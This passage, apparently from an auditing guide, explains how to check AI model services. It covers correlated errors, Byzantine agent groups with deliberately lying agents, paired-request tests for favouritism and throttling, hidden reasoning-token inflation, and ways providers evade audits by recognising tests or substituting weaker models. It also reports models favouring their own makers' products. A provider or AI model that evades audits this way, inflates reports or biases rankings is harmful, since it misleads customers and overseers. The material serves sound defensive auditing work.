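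The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Suppose model A misreads 55% of clauses in scanned contracts, model B misreads 55% in very long ones, and each misreads 5% everywhere else. If clauses in scanned contracts and clauses in very long ones each make up a tenth of the total, with no overlap, both models are wrong on only 0.75% of clauses, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This is the best argument for choosing components that work in different ways. A program that looks for dollar amounts by pattern matching performs poorly, but its mistakes have little in common with a language model's.

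Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language helped little. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

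Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the average is about 173, so voting helped mainly by outvoting this program. Voting did much less to correct the common mistake, because the vote failed whenever two of the three programs made it. None of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so a customer who had found the best agent first would have gained nothing from a vote.

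### Shared errors in language models

Language models learn from overlapping text, so their answers to factual questions may have similar weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on a four-option test, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, 349 models averaged 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

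Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies can share them too. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of these shared mistakes. Using a second model as a judge has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

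A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

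Some of those shared errors came from the questions. A few referred to a document that the models hadn't received, and one had a misprinted answer. The vote also gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%. Still, it beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%, so a buyer picking a model at random would have been better off with the vote. The result supports using known-answer tests to find the best model before paying for several.

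Voting and averaging can help even less when the answers are estimates of quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been random around the right value, it would have fallen by 74 to 79%. A model that overestimates a quantity usually does so every time, so the thirty answers varied little compared with the error they shared. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with asking each one repeatedly, but no mixture beat the best model.

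Letting the copies discuss their answers made their agreement less informative. After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error its members shared had hardly changed. A harness that uses disagreement as a warning sign should therefore collect all the answers before any model sees another's.

These results don't show what kind of variety helps most. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) varied the model, the programming language and the prompt on 224 programming problems. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if errors were independent, and what share of that improvement voting achieved.

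| What the three versions had in common | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and mixing prompts hardly mattered. Even so, the gain from voting was small. A single program was right 88% of the time, a vote of three 90% and a vote of five 91%. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, but the better model of the two reached 98% alone. The researchers also examined roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake, ignoring how the values were arranged on a grid.

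The studies disagree about whether stronger models are more likely to fail in the same ways. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. In the programming study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, and the least correlated pair included one of the strongest models. The studies used different measures, as Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong choices and the programming study counted failures on the same tests. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of Kim and colleagues' result, because good models would agree on a correct option that the key marks as wrong. None of these studies includes the newest models of late 2026, so an auditor shouldn't assume either pattern.

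Measuring the overlap directly is easier. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. If two models each miss 100 of 1,000 known-answer questions, the expected number that both miss is 10. If they both miss 40, the ratio is 4. The auditor should calculate this ratio on the city's own contracts, since models that make different mistakes in mathematics can make the same ones in procurement law.

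When known-answer questions are scarce, comparing the models' ordinary writing gives a weak hint of which ones make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts through a file compressor. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording. The researchers corrected for how often each character occurs and compared the result with shared errors on ten other tests. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. After allowing for meaning and ability, the correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was only about −0.22, so the method can help an auditor draw up a shortlist but can't replace a test of joint errors.

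### Groups of agents that decide among themselves

Some researchers let language-model agents exchange answers and reach a decision without a central caller. The limit of one-third faulty members applies in this setting, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported going far beyond it in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. In their experiments, groups of seven agents reached the right answer with six faulty members. The method gives more weight to agents with higher confidence. In its stronger version, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is correct. When all seven agents could exchange messages, every agent ended with the right answer to every question.

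The six faulty agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, that answered as well as they could and weren't trying to deceive anyone. Each task had ten questions, chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a confidence measure can pick out one good answer among seven. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers members that lie about anything, including their confidence. The weaker version, in which agents state their own confidence, ended with 90% accuracy in mathematics but only 30% on questions about safety.

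*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the version in which agents state their confidence, with one of seven agents giving poor answers while claiming complete certainty. In a group built on GPT-5 and GPT-4o, average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. When three lying agents were grouped with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents on competition mathematics, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%.

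Lee and colleagues propose a rival method in which each agent scores the other answers itself and discards the worst. It kept the honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 93%, which is a great improvement. But all four honest agents had solved every problem before the exchange began, so a plain vote on the seven initial answers would have been right every time, by four to three. Even the better method of discussion therefore did some harm.

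Other work suggests that models are poor at the process of reaching agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on any one of the whole numbers they had started with, when none of them had a reason to prefer one number. An ordinary program could do this in a single round by taking the smallest. With no faulty agents, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of their runs. Their success rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention that members might be malicious and 59.1% when it did.

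Adding malicious agents reduced success further. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely agreed on a bad number. For an auditor, a stalled group is at least easier to notice than a wrong answer. The malicious agents were fairly limited, though, since they had to send the same message to everyone.

Anand and Pappas found similar failures with a small Llama model, well inside the range where the theorem guarantees that some procedure works. They then added a simple program that filters the list of proposals before each agent sees it, removing as many from the top and from the bottom as there are faulty agents. In one set of ten trials with two faulty agents among 17, the groups agreed once without the program and every time with it. It also worked with more faulty agents than the theorem allows for, but only because those agents always pushed towards the extremes. They note that an attacker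 who proposed moderate numbers could get past it.

These two studies used small models, and the newest models may well be better at reaching agreement, but that doesn't change the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a more cautious design that requires an honest majority. Some agents write answers, and others score them on five criteria, including invented facts and faulty logic. The system combines the scores with a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of scores, so a few dishonest scorers can't move the result far. This doesn't protect against most of the scorers honestly making the same mistake.

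It is safer and simpler for the auditor's agent if the harness sends each question to each provider separately, keeps the first answers and compares them with ordinary code. No provider can then influence another's answer or give its own more weight by expressing certainty.

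## Finding favouritism and throttling with paired requests

A service can return only true items and still be biased in which items it selects, how it orders them or how quickly it responds. Suppose the city needs printers, and the auditor's agent looks for them with a shopping tool whose owner also makes printers. The tool lists ten real printers at their real prices and puts the owner's first, but that printer may be the best. A second tool might rank the printers differently, but that wouldn't show which tool is biased.

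The auditor can test for favouritism or throttling with *paired requests*, which are identical except for one suspected feature, such as the brand, the customer's account, the region or the time of day. The auditor sends many pairs, randomly chooses which request in each pair goes first, and tests whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

### A worked example

Suppose the auditor writes 100 different shopping requests, each with descriptions of several printers for the tool to rank. The owner's printer comes first in 70. The auditor swaps the brand names of the owner's printer and a rival's printer, then sends the requests again. The owner's printer, now under the rival's name, comes first in 50.

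The printer still comes first 50% of the time under another name, so the evidence of favouritism is the drop of 20 percentage points, rather than the 70% itself. If the two sets of requests were independent, the standard error of that drop would be 6.8 points, giving a 95% interval of 7 to 33 points.

Pairing usually narrows the interval. Suppose the printer lost first place in 30 pairs after the swap, gained it in 10 and kept the same result in 60. The standard error is then

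√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/100) / 100 = 0.06,

or 6 points, and the interval is 8 to 32 points. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the name made no difference. The worst case for the auditor is an erratic tool with 50 losses and 30 gains, and even then the p-value is only about 3%.

The 100 requests have to differ, because repeating one request 100 times shows only how the tool handles that request. The swap also works only if the tool can rank descriptions the auditor supplies, as a rented model can. A live shop ranks its own catalogue, so the auditor can vary only the request.

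### Five ways to audit a platform

US government economists developed this kind of test in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing online platforms in a similar way.

An old case involving American Airlines resembles the printer example. The airline owned SABRE, a system travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Its staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and American's flights often came first even when they were much longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was the "competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. In 1984 regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request.

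| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the ranking program | Companies keep it secret, and its behaviour also depends on their data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Collects ordinary users' reports or results | Users differ in many ways, and they misremember |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automated queries | It may break the platform's terms, and it can't show causes unless it varies one feature at random |
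| Sock puppet audit | Uses programs that pose as different users | It deceives the platform and may be illegal |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to send chosen requests | It costs more |

Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourced audits, largely because US computer-misuse law made automated accounts risky. An agent's owner is in a better position because providers expect automated requests from paying customers. If the contract allows a second account, a sock puppet audit with two accounts is therefore the natural choice.

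### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the evidence included about 1.7 billion search queries. Google's service appeared at or near the top of the page, while even the best-placed rival appeared on page four on average. The first ordinary result received about 35% of clicks, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Part of that gap comes from position itself rather than better results, because moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

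Google disputed the baseline. In one experiment it removed its shopping boxes for some users, and rivals received almost the same traffic from them as from a control group. It also compared countries that had the boxes, such as the United Kingdom, with similar countries that didn't, such as Ireland, and found that rivals' traffic followed similar trends.

The General Court rejected both of Google's studies in 2021 because they removed only the boxes in which Google promoted its own service. Google had also ranked rivals with algorithms that tended to push them down and did not apply to its own service. Rivals ranked just as low in both groups, so the comparison could not measure the harm from their low ranking. The court held that a valid comparison would have to remove the whole practice. An auditor can make the same mistake by swapping only brand names when the tool also favours its owner's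 web address.

The EU's highest court confirmed the outcome in September 2024 (Heimann, *The End of the Google Shopping Saga*, 2024). In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €460 million, under the Digital Markets Act, for favouring its own services in search, including shopping, hotels, transport and sports results. Talks continue on how the decision applies to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

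### What counts as a fair ranking

Results seldom have an agreed correct order. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) notes that shopping has no single right product. The Commission avoided this problem by objecting to unequal treatment and leaving Google free to choose its relevance criteria. Most outside auditors can't see whether a provider applies the same rules to everyone, so they choose a baseline to answer a narrower question.

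One baseline for detecting favouritism is that equal content should get equal rank. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models 24 shopping questions, each with five product pages to rank. They changed the names on one page, kept the rest of its text the same and balanced the order of the pages. Over 38,400 rankings, the page's average rank was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a loss of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). About 0.14 places of that loss came from the invented product name and the other 0.30 from the brand.

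Fame made no clear difference among real brands that didn't own the page. The models seem to have penalized unfamiliar names more than they rewarded famous ones. Whether that is unfair is debatable, and Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control. A city buying printers might also reasonably prefer a maker that is likely to be in business in five years.

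The effect may also be small when products really differ. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten products that were identical except for brand, with one real brand and nine invented ones. For USB cables and batteries, they picked the real brand in every valid trial, but this preference disappeared as soon as any sign of quality favoured another product.

Models with no link to the suspected company provide another baseline. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code that needed an outside service, such as cloud storage. They compared how often ten models chose a service from their own maker or its partner with how often three unaffiliated models chose the same company. In one messaging task, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and all the others used Google's. Amazon's models look biased on that task, but Google's don't,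 because the unaffiliated models also chose Google's service.

Across 20 scenarios, six of the ten models favoured their affiliated company by statistically significant margins of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects as agents, the largest gap was 39.2 points. This baseline can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

Results on whether models favour their makers vary by model and task. In 20 of 24 tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model gave higher ratings to job candidates or software that matched their assigned identity. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence. GPT-5.5's estimate didn't change when the question included OpenAI's name, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it included Google's. An auditor therefore has to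 test the model the city uses.

### Sponsors and hidden advertisements

A service's operator can get the cleanest baseline by choosing sponsored products at random. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) did this with a fifth of its products, so without any influence people should pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes the results for 2,012 participants choosing e-books. Many more people chose sponsored books when a chatbot promoted them than when ordinary search placed them high in the results. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment is clearer evidence of influence than of harm.

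Software agents respond to labels too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to choose a product, which gives sellers a reason to leave the tag off. A tag marking a product as the platform's overall pick made agents much more likely to choose it. Position on the page also had a large effect, which differed between models.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for paid items in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). Of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination, which makes the ads hard for an agent to notice.

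They also sent repeated and altered queries to 171 of these tools. To measure the overlap between two sets of ads, they divided the number of ads that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.938, so the ads varied somewhat even when the query stayed the same. Asking about the same topic with a different intent, usually by adding a wish to buy, cut the overlap by 0.40. The tools matched their ads to the request, but each tool's labelling stayed the same.

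The customer can sometimes reduce the slant by asking for a comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about thirty tokens removed the sponsorship effect in all twelve models, except for harmful sponsored products.

### How Wehe detects throttled traffic

Internet providers can slow down some kinds of traffic without changing the content. Wehe, a phone app, detects this by sending the same traffic in both a recognizable and an unrecognizable form. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and a year of results.

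The researchers first record the data that an app such as YouTube exchanges while it plays a video. Wehe replays the recording between the user's phone and its own server. It also replays a control version with the same packet sizes and timing but with every bit inverted, so that network equipment looking for YouTube's traffic doesn't recognize it. The researchers avoided random data for the control because some networks also treated random data differently.

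Wehe takes at least 100 speed readings from each replay and compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It flags a difference only if the result is significant at the 5% level, repeated tests on subsamples nearly always agree, and the average speeds differ by at least 10%. It then runs a second pair of replays and reports throttling only if both pairs show it. The researchers randomized the order of the replays and found no sign that one affected the next.

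A weak phone signal can still distort a single test, so the researchers pooled results from users of the same provider. Throttled connections should cluster around one speed. On the US network Sprint, YouTube replays clustered near 2 and 10 megabits per second, while the controls clustered only near 10. The cluster near 10 was therefore not specific to YouTube, and the throttling rate was 2 megabits per second.

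The study covered 1,045,413 tests by 126,249 users. Of the 144 internet providers with enough data, 30 throttled or blocked at least one app, in seven countries. Most cases involved video on mobile networks, and the most common limit was 1.5 megabits per second. Laboratory tests with SIM cards from the four largest US mobile companies agreed with the users' data.

T-Mobile let about 7 megabytes of a Netflix video through at full speed before slowing it down, so a very short test would have missed the throttling. Wehe can't detect throttling that is triggered by a server's address or a customer's total traffic, because both replays share those features.

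### Speed, length and effort in model services

An auditor who suspects that a model provider throttles heavy users can send the same requests from the agent's busy account and from a new account. Both requests in a pair should go out at nearly the same time and from the same place. If both accounts slow down together, the cause is probably load on the service, but if only the busy account slows down, the provider may be treating it differently.

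The auditor should record several timing measures, because too many different causes affect total response time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) separates time to first token, the wait between a request and the first piece of output, from the speed at which the rest is generated. It recommends publishing percentiles, such as the time within which 95% of replies arrive. A few extreme delays can distort an average, and *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found such delays in ordinary use.

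Slow answers are weak evidence of throttling, because heavy load can also cause them. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), raising the number of simultaneous requests to the same model from 8 to 56 cut the share of valid reasoning answers that arrived in time from about 79% to 1.4%. *WANSpec* (2026) measured Claude 3 Haiku's time to first token across Amazon's cloud regions and found daily patterns consistent with queues at busy hours. At some hours, a server on another continent responded faster than one in the same region.

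A queue delays answers but doesn't make them shorter or worse. If answers also become shorter, use less reasoning or fail more known-answer questions at busy hours, the provider may be using less computation on each one. The auditor should set the reasoning effort explicitly, because a change to the default, like the one in Claude Code in March 2026, could be mistaken for throttling.

Reasoning length varies a lot, so this comparison needs repetition. Suppose the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a typical request. Detecting a 20% fall with 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate takes about

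2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 79

answers from each account or time of day.

### Reasoning tokens the customer can't see

Many providers charge for reasoning tokens but show the customer only a summary, or nothing. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request billed for 2,624 reasoning tokens. A provider could do less reasoning than the customer expects, or report more than it did. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term *token inflation* for adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer.

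*AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools* (2026) found that the usage report and the invoice agreed exactly for 40 requests to Claude and Gemini, but such a match is not conclusive because both numbers came from the provider.

Researchers have proposed several stronger audits. *Predictive Auditing* uses the prompt and the answer to estimate how much reasoning a request should need. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider submit a coded record of its hidden tokens to a trusted third party. In experiments, it detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) adds up statistical evidence over successive reports, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. It never flagged an honest provider in its trials, but the providers were simulated.

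These results don't show whether any commercial provider inflates its bills. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Token Inflation* (2026) that an audit can't establish the true token count if its evidence comes from the provider. An auditor can still use reported counts to spot changes between accounts or hours, and can check them against response times. If 2,624 reported reasoning tokens apparently took five seconds, the model would have had to write about 525 tokens a second. If its visible text arrives much more slowly, the auditor has reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

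### Errors that imitate or hide a slant

*Caching*, the reuse of stored results, can hide a real difference if the service returns its first reply for both requests in a pair. It can also make the second request faster, because the server has already processed the text they share. Sending the two requests in random order prevents this from always favouring the same version. Starting a new session for each request and beginning each with a different meaningless reference number also helps. Some pairs should be identical apart from that number, so the auditor can measure ordinary variation.

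Personalization can look like favouritism. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 11.7% of Google results differed between otherwise identical users. In its own tests of an AI search service, English questions tended to produce global suppliers, while questions in the local language produced a local supplier in every run. The auditor should therefore vary language and location separately. Accounts with no history make a cleaner comparison, but the agent relies on the results its own account receives, so the auditor should test both.

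An auditor who sends all the requests from one account before starting on the other can mistake the effect of a busy period for a difference in treatment. Sending both requests in each pair at the same time avoids this. Comparisons between times of day can't use simultaneous pairs, so the auditor should repeat them over several weeks to keep one unusual afternoon from skewing the result.

Testing many features adds false alarms, just as testing every hour does. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Holm method, which Monaco and colleagues used for their main comparisons, corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, or 0.25%. If the printer test had the smallest of 20 p-values, it would narrowly meet that threshold with the paired analysis, at 0.22%, but not if the auditor ignored the pairing, which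 would raise the p-value to about 0.39%.

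## Auditing a provider that recognises the test

The tests so far rely on a provider handling test requests like any others. That holds when faults are accidental, but a provider that saves money by using a weaker model has a reason to give its best service to anyone who might be checking.

Meta runs a public ad library that regulators can search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. This made Meta look compliant and spared it the cost of verifying ads systematically.

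### How evasion weakens a test

A provider can treat requests that look like tests differently from other requests. If it recognises all the test questions and sends them all to the real model, the auditor measures the real model's score, and asking more questions doesn't help. If it recognises nine in ten, the fault appears in tests at a tenth of its true rate. Published tests are the easiest to recognise, and Cai and colleagues warn that such evasion can easily defeat benchmarks and questions about a model's identity.

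A provider can also withhold information that a test needs. After researchers showed that one API setting let them reconstruct a model's scores for every possible next token, several major providers removed or restricted the setting. In March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed returned no log probabilities. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can blame a low score on a high temperature. But companies have ordinary reasons to withhold these details, such as fear that competitors will copy the model, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of cheating.

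### Substitution on a fraction of requests

Another way to evade a test is to serve the weaker model only some of the time. Suppose the real model's answers follow a distribution P, the substitute's follow Q, and the provider uses the substitute for a share s of requests, chosen at random. The auditor then sees the mixture (1 − s)P + sQ, which differs from P by s(Q − P). Model Equality Testing, which compares answers from the endpoint and a trusted copy, measures a squared distance, so

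distance under partial substitution = s² × distance under full substitution.

At 20% substitution, the distance of 2.2 in the snow plough example would fall to about 0.09. Chance variation in this distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so detecting a substitution rate of s takes about 1/s² times as many answers as detecting full substitution. The table is based on the assumption that 250 answers are enough to detect full substitution.

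| Share of requests affected | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 6,250 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 2,500,000 |

Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70B Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. The equality test works well on these models when every answer comes from the 8-bit version. When only 20% of answers did and the sample size stayed the same, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

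The test is still useful despite that result. Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than $1 each, so one with 25 times as many answers should cost less than $25. A provider that substitutes on 20% of requests also gets only a fifth of the savings it would get from substituting on all of them. An auditor who can detect 10% substitution therefore limits what a provider can gain undetected, though some cheating remains possible.

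A method that can judge each answer separately has a much easier task, because the number of answers it needs grows roughly as 1/s, where s is the share of answers that come from the substitute. At 20% substitution, 14 randomly chosen answers have a 95% chance of including at least one from the substitute. Token-DiFR, which replays an answer on a trusted copy of the model, comes close to judging answers separately for 4-bit quantization, because it needs only about 300 tokens to detect it.

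### Hiding the audit questions from the provider

A small change in the answers can also decide a fairness audit. Suppose the city rents a service that clears suppliers for bidding, and the auditor submits 200 local suppliers and 200 from elsewhere. The service clears 40% of the local suppliers and 29% of the others, a gap of 11 percentage points, and the limit is 10. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so the provider can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. Godinot and colleagues give the general minimum as

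changes needed = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up to a whole number.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include *canaries*, questions to which the auditor already knows the service's true answer. If the provider changes m of n answers and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognized, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

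If the provider changes two in 400 answers and q is 0.8, five canaries catch it about 2% of the time, and 50 catch it about 18%.

Godinot and colleagues propose an *oblivious audit*, in which the provider never learns which answers the auditor reads. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate questions, such as questions about 2,000 suppliers. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then secretly picks 400 answers at random and retrieves them by *private information retrieval*. The auditor encrypts the position of each answer it wants, and the provider's computer combines this encrypted request with the whole table of answers to produce an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The auditor can also check that the table still matches the digest.

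This prevents the provider from changing only the answers that count. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 suppliers and leave a margin for the luck of the draw. According to the paper's theorem, the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it makes

(true gap − allowed gap + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

changes, where n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit and in the candidate set. This number is enough for the provider to pass, but the theorem doesn't prove that fewer would fail.

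In the supplier example, a provider that changes just ten of the 2,000 answers brings the overall gap down to the limit and has about an even chance of passing. Fifty canaries would catch it 18% of the time, the same as in the ordinary audit. To be nearly sure of passing, the provider might remove the whole gap, which takes 110 changes, and the canaries would then catch it about 89% of the time. The oblivious audit therefore mainly deters a provider that needs to be nearly sure of passing.

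The researchers simulated providers that wanted to hide half of their unfairness. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for racial gaps in predictions of reoffending, and from 20% to 36% for gender gaps in credit data. For language gaps in hate-speech detection, where one group was very small, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. These improvements are probably too optimistic, because the researchers assumed that the provider would remove its entire gap. They assumed this because the theorem's margin was larger than the allowed gap in all seven simulated cases.

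After some one-time preparation, each retrieval from a table of about a million yes-or-no answers takes about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data. Answering every candidate question takes more work than the retrieval. The auditor also needs the authority to make the provider take part, and the candidate questions must resemble the service's real work. A provider that knows the candidate questions can still treat all of them better than its customers' requests.

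### Prior knowledge and access to the model

An auditor can also look for manipulation by comparing the provider's answers with independently labelled examples. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who rejects a provider if its answers disagree with those labels too often. The paper proves that the labels must stay private, because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and honest.

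Private labels helped, but often not enough. On census and photo data, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the rejection threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained and increased the number of audit examples from 100 to 5,000. The unfairness a platform could hide fell to zero in one of four cases, which was detecting smiles. In the other three, platforms could always hide some. Good models rarely disagree about smiles, so the auditor can set a strict threshold, but on harder tasks a manipulated answer looks like an honest mistake. This is another reason to use questions that a working service almost never gets wrong.

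*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far extra data or computing power can make up for limited access to a model. In one experiment, a developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. The auditor trained a small neural network to recognize these answers, and the researchers scored the network on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

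When the network was given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its score stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the model's raw output before rounding to yes or no raised the score by 0.08 on average. Internal values from the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and those from the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 questions per model brought little further improvement.

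Other audits depend less on access. More questions and a larger network improved estimates of a fairness gap much more than access to the model's internals did. In detecting lies by language models, detectors using 3,000 transcripts without internal values scored 0.90, while those using 100 transcripts with one internal layer scored 0.92. The best detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

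The manipulation result comes from small artificial classifiers with five inputs, and the network had to judge each answer on its own. The result doesn't apply to an auditor who knows the right answer or can ask the same question from another account. But it suggests that an auditor who can see only final answers should pay for a reference before buying more test questions.

### Checks that don't look like tests

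The most practical defence is to draw checks from the agent's real traffic. The harness saves every request and reply, and the auditor later picks some at random. The provider can't give those requests special treatment, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. The auditor compares replies from the contracts database with the paper files, and replays exchanges with an open-weight model on a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditing a model this way requires no extra work from the provider, because the output tokens are the evidence.

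This works only if the log contains the exact input, including any system prompt. For replays, it must also contain the sampling settings and any seed. If a reseller provides a closed model, the auditor can resend the requests to the developer's official endpoint, but that exposes the contracts to another company, so the city needs permission to share them.

An auditor can also send paired requests from two accounts, one belonging to the city's audit office and one with no visible connection to it, to check whether the provider treats known auditors better than other customers. This works only if the provider can't link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or the requests themselves. If the provider serves a weaker model to everyone, both accounts will get the same poor answers, so the auditor still needs an outside reference for comparison.

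### Hardware attestation

Some methods have the provider supply evidence of how it produced each answer. These methods can be much stronger than tests, but they need the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for rented models, found only one defence, Model Equality Testing, that a customer can run alone against a dishonest provider.

*Attestation* is hardware-signed evidence of which program and model are running. The provider loads them into a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes and signs a hash of them, which is a short code that changes if any part of the program or model changes. The customer compares this hash with the published one for the approved program and weights.

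Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, which a busy provider could easily tolerate.

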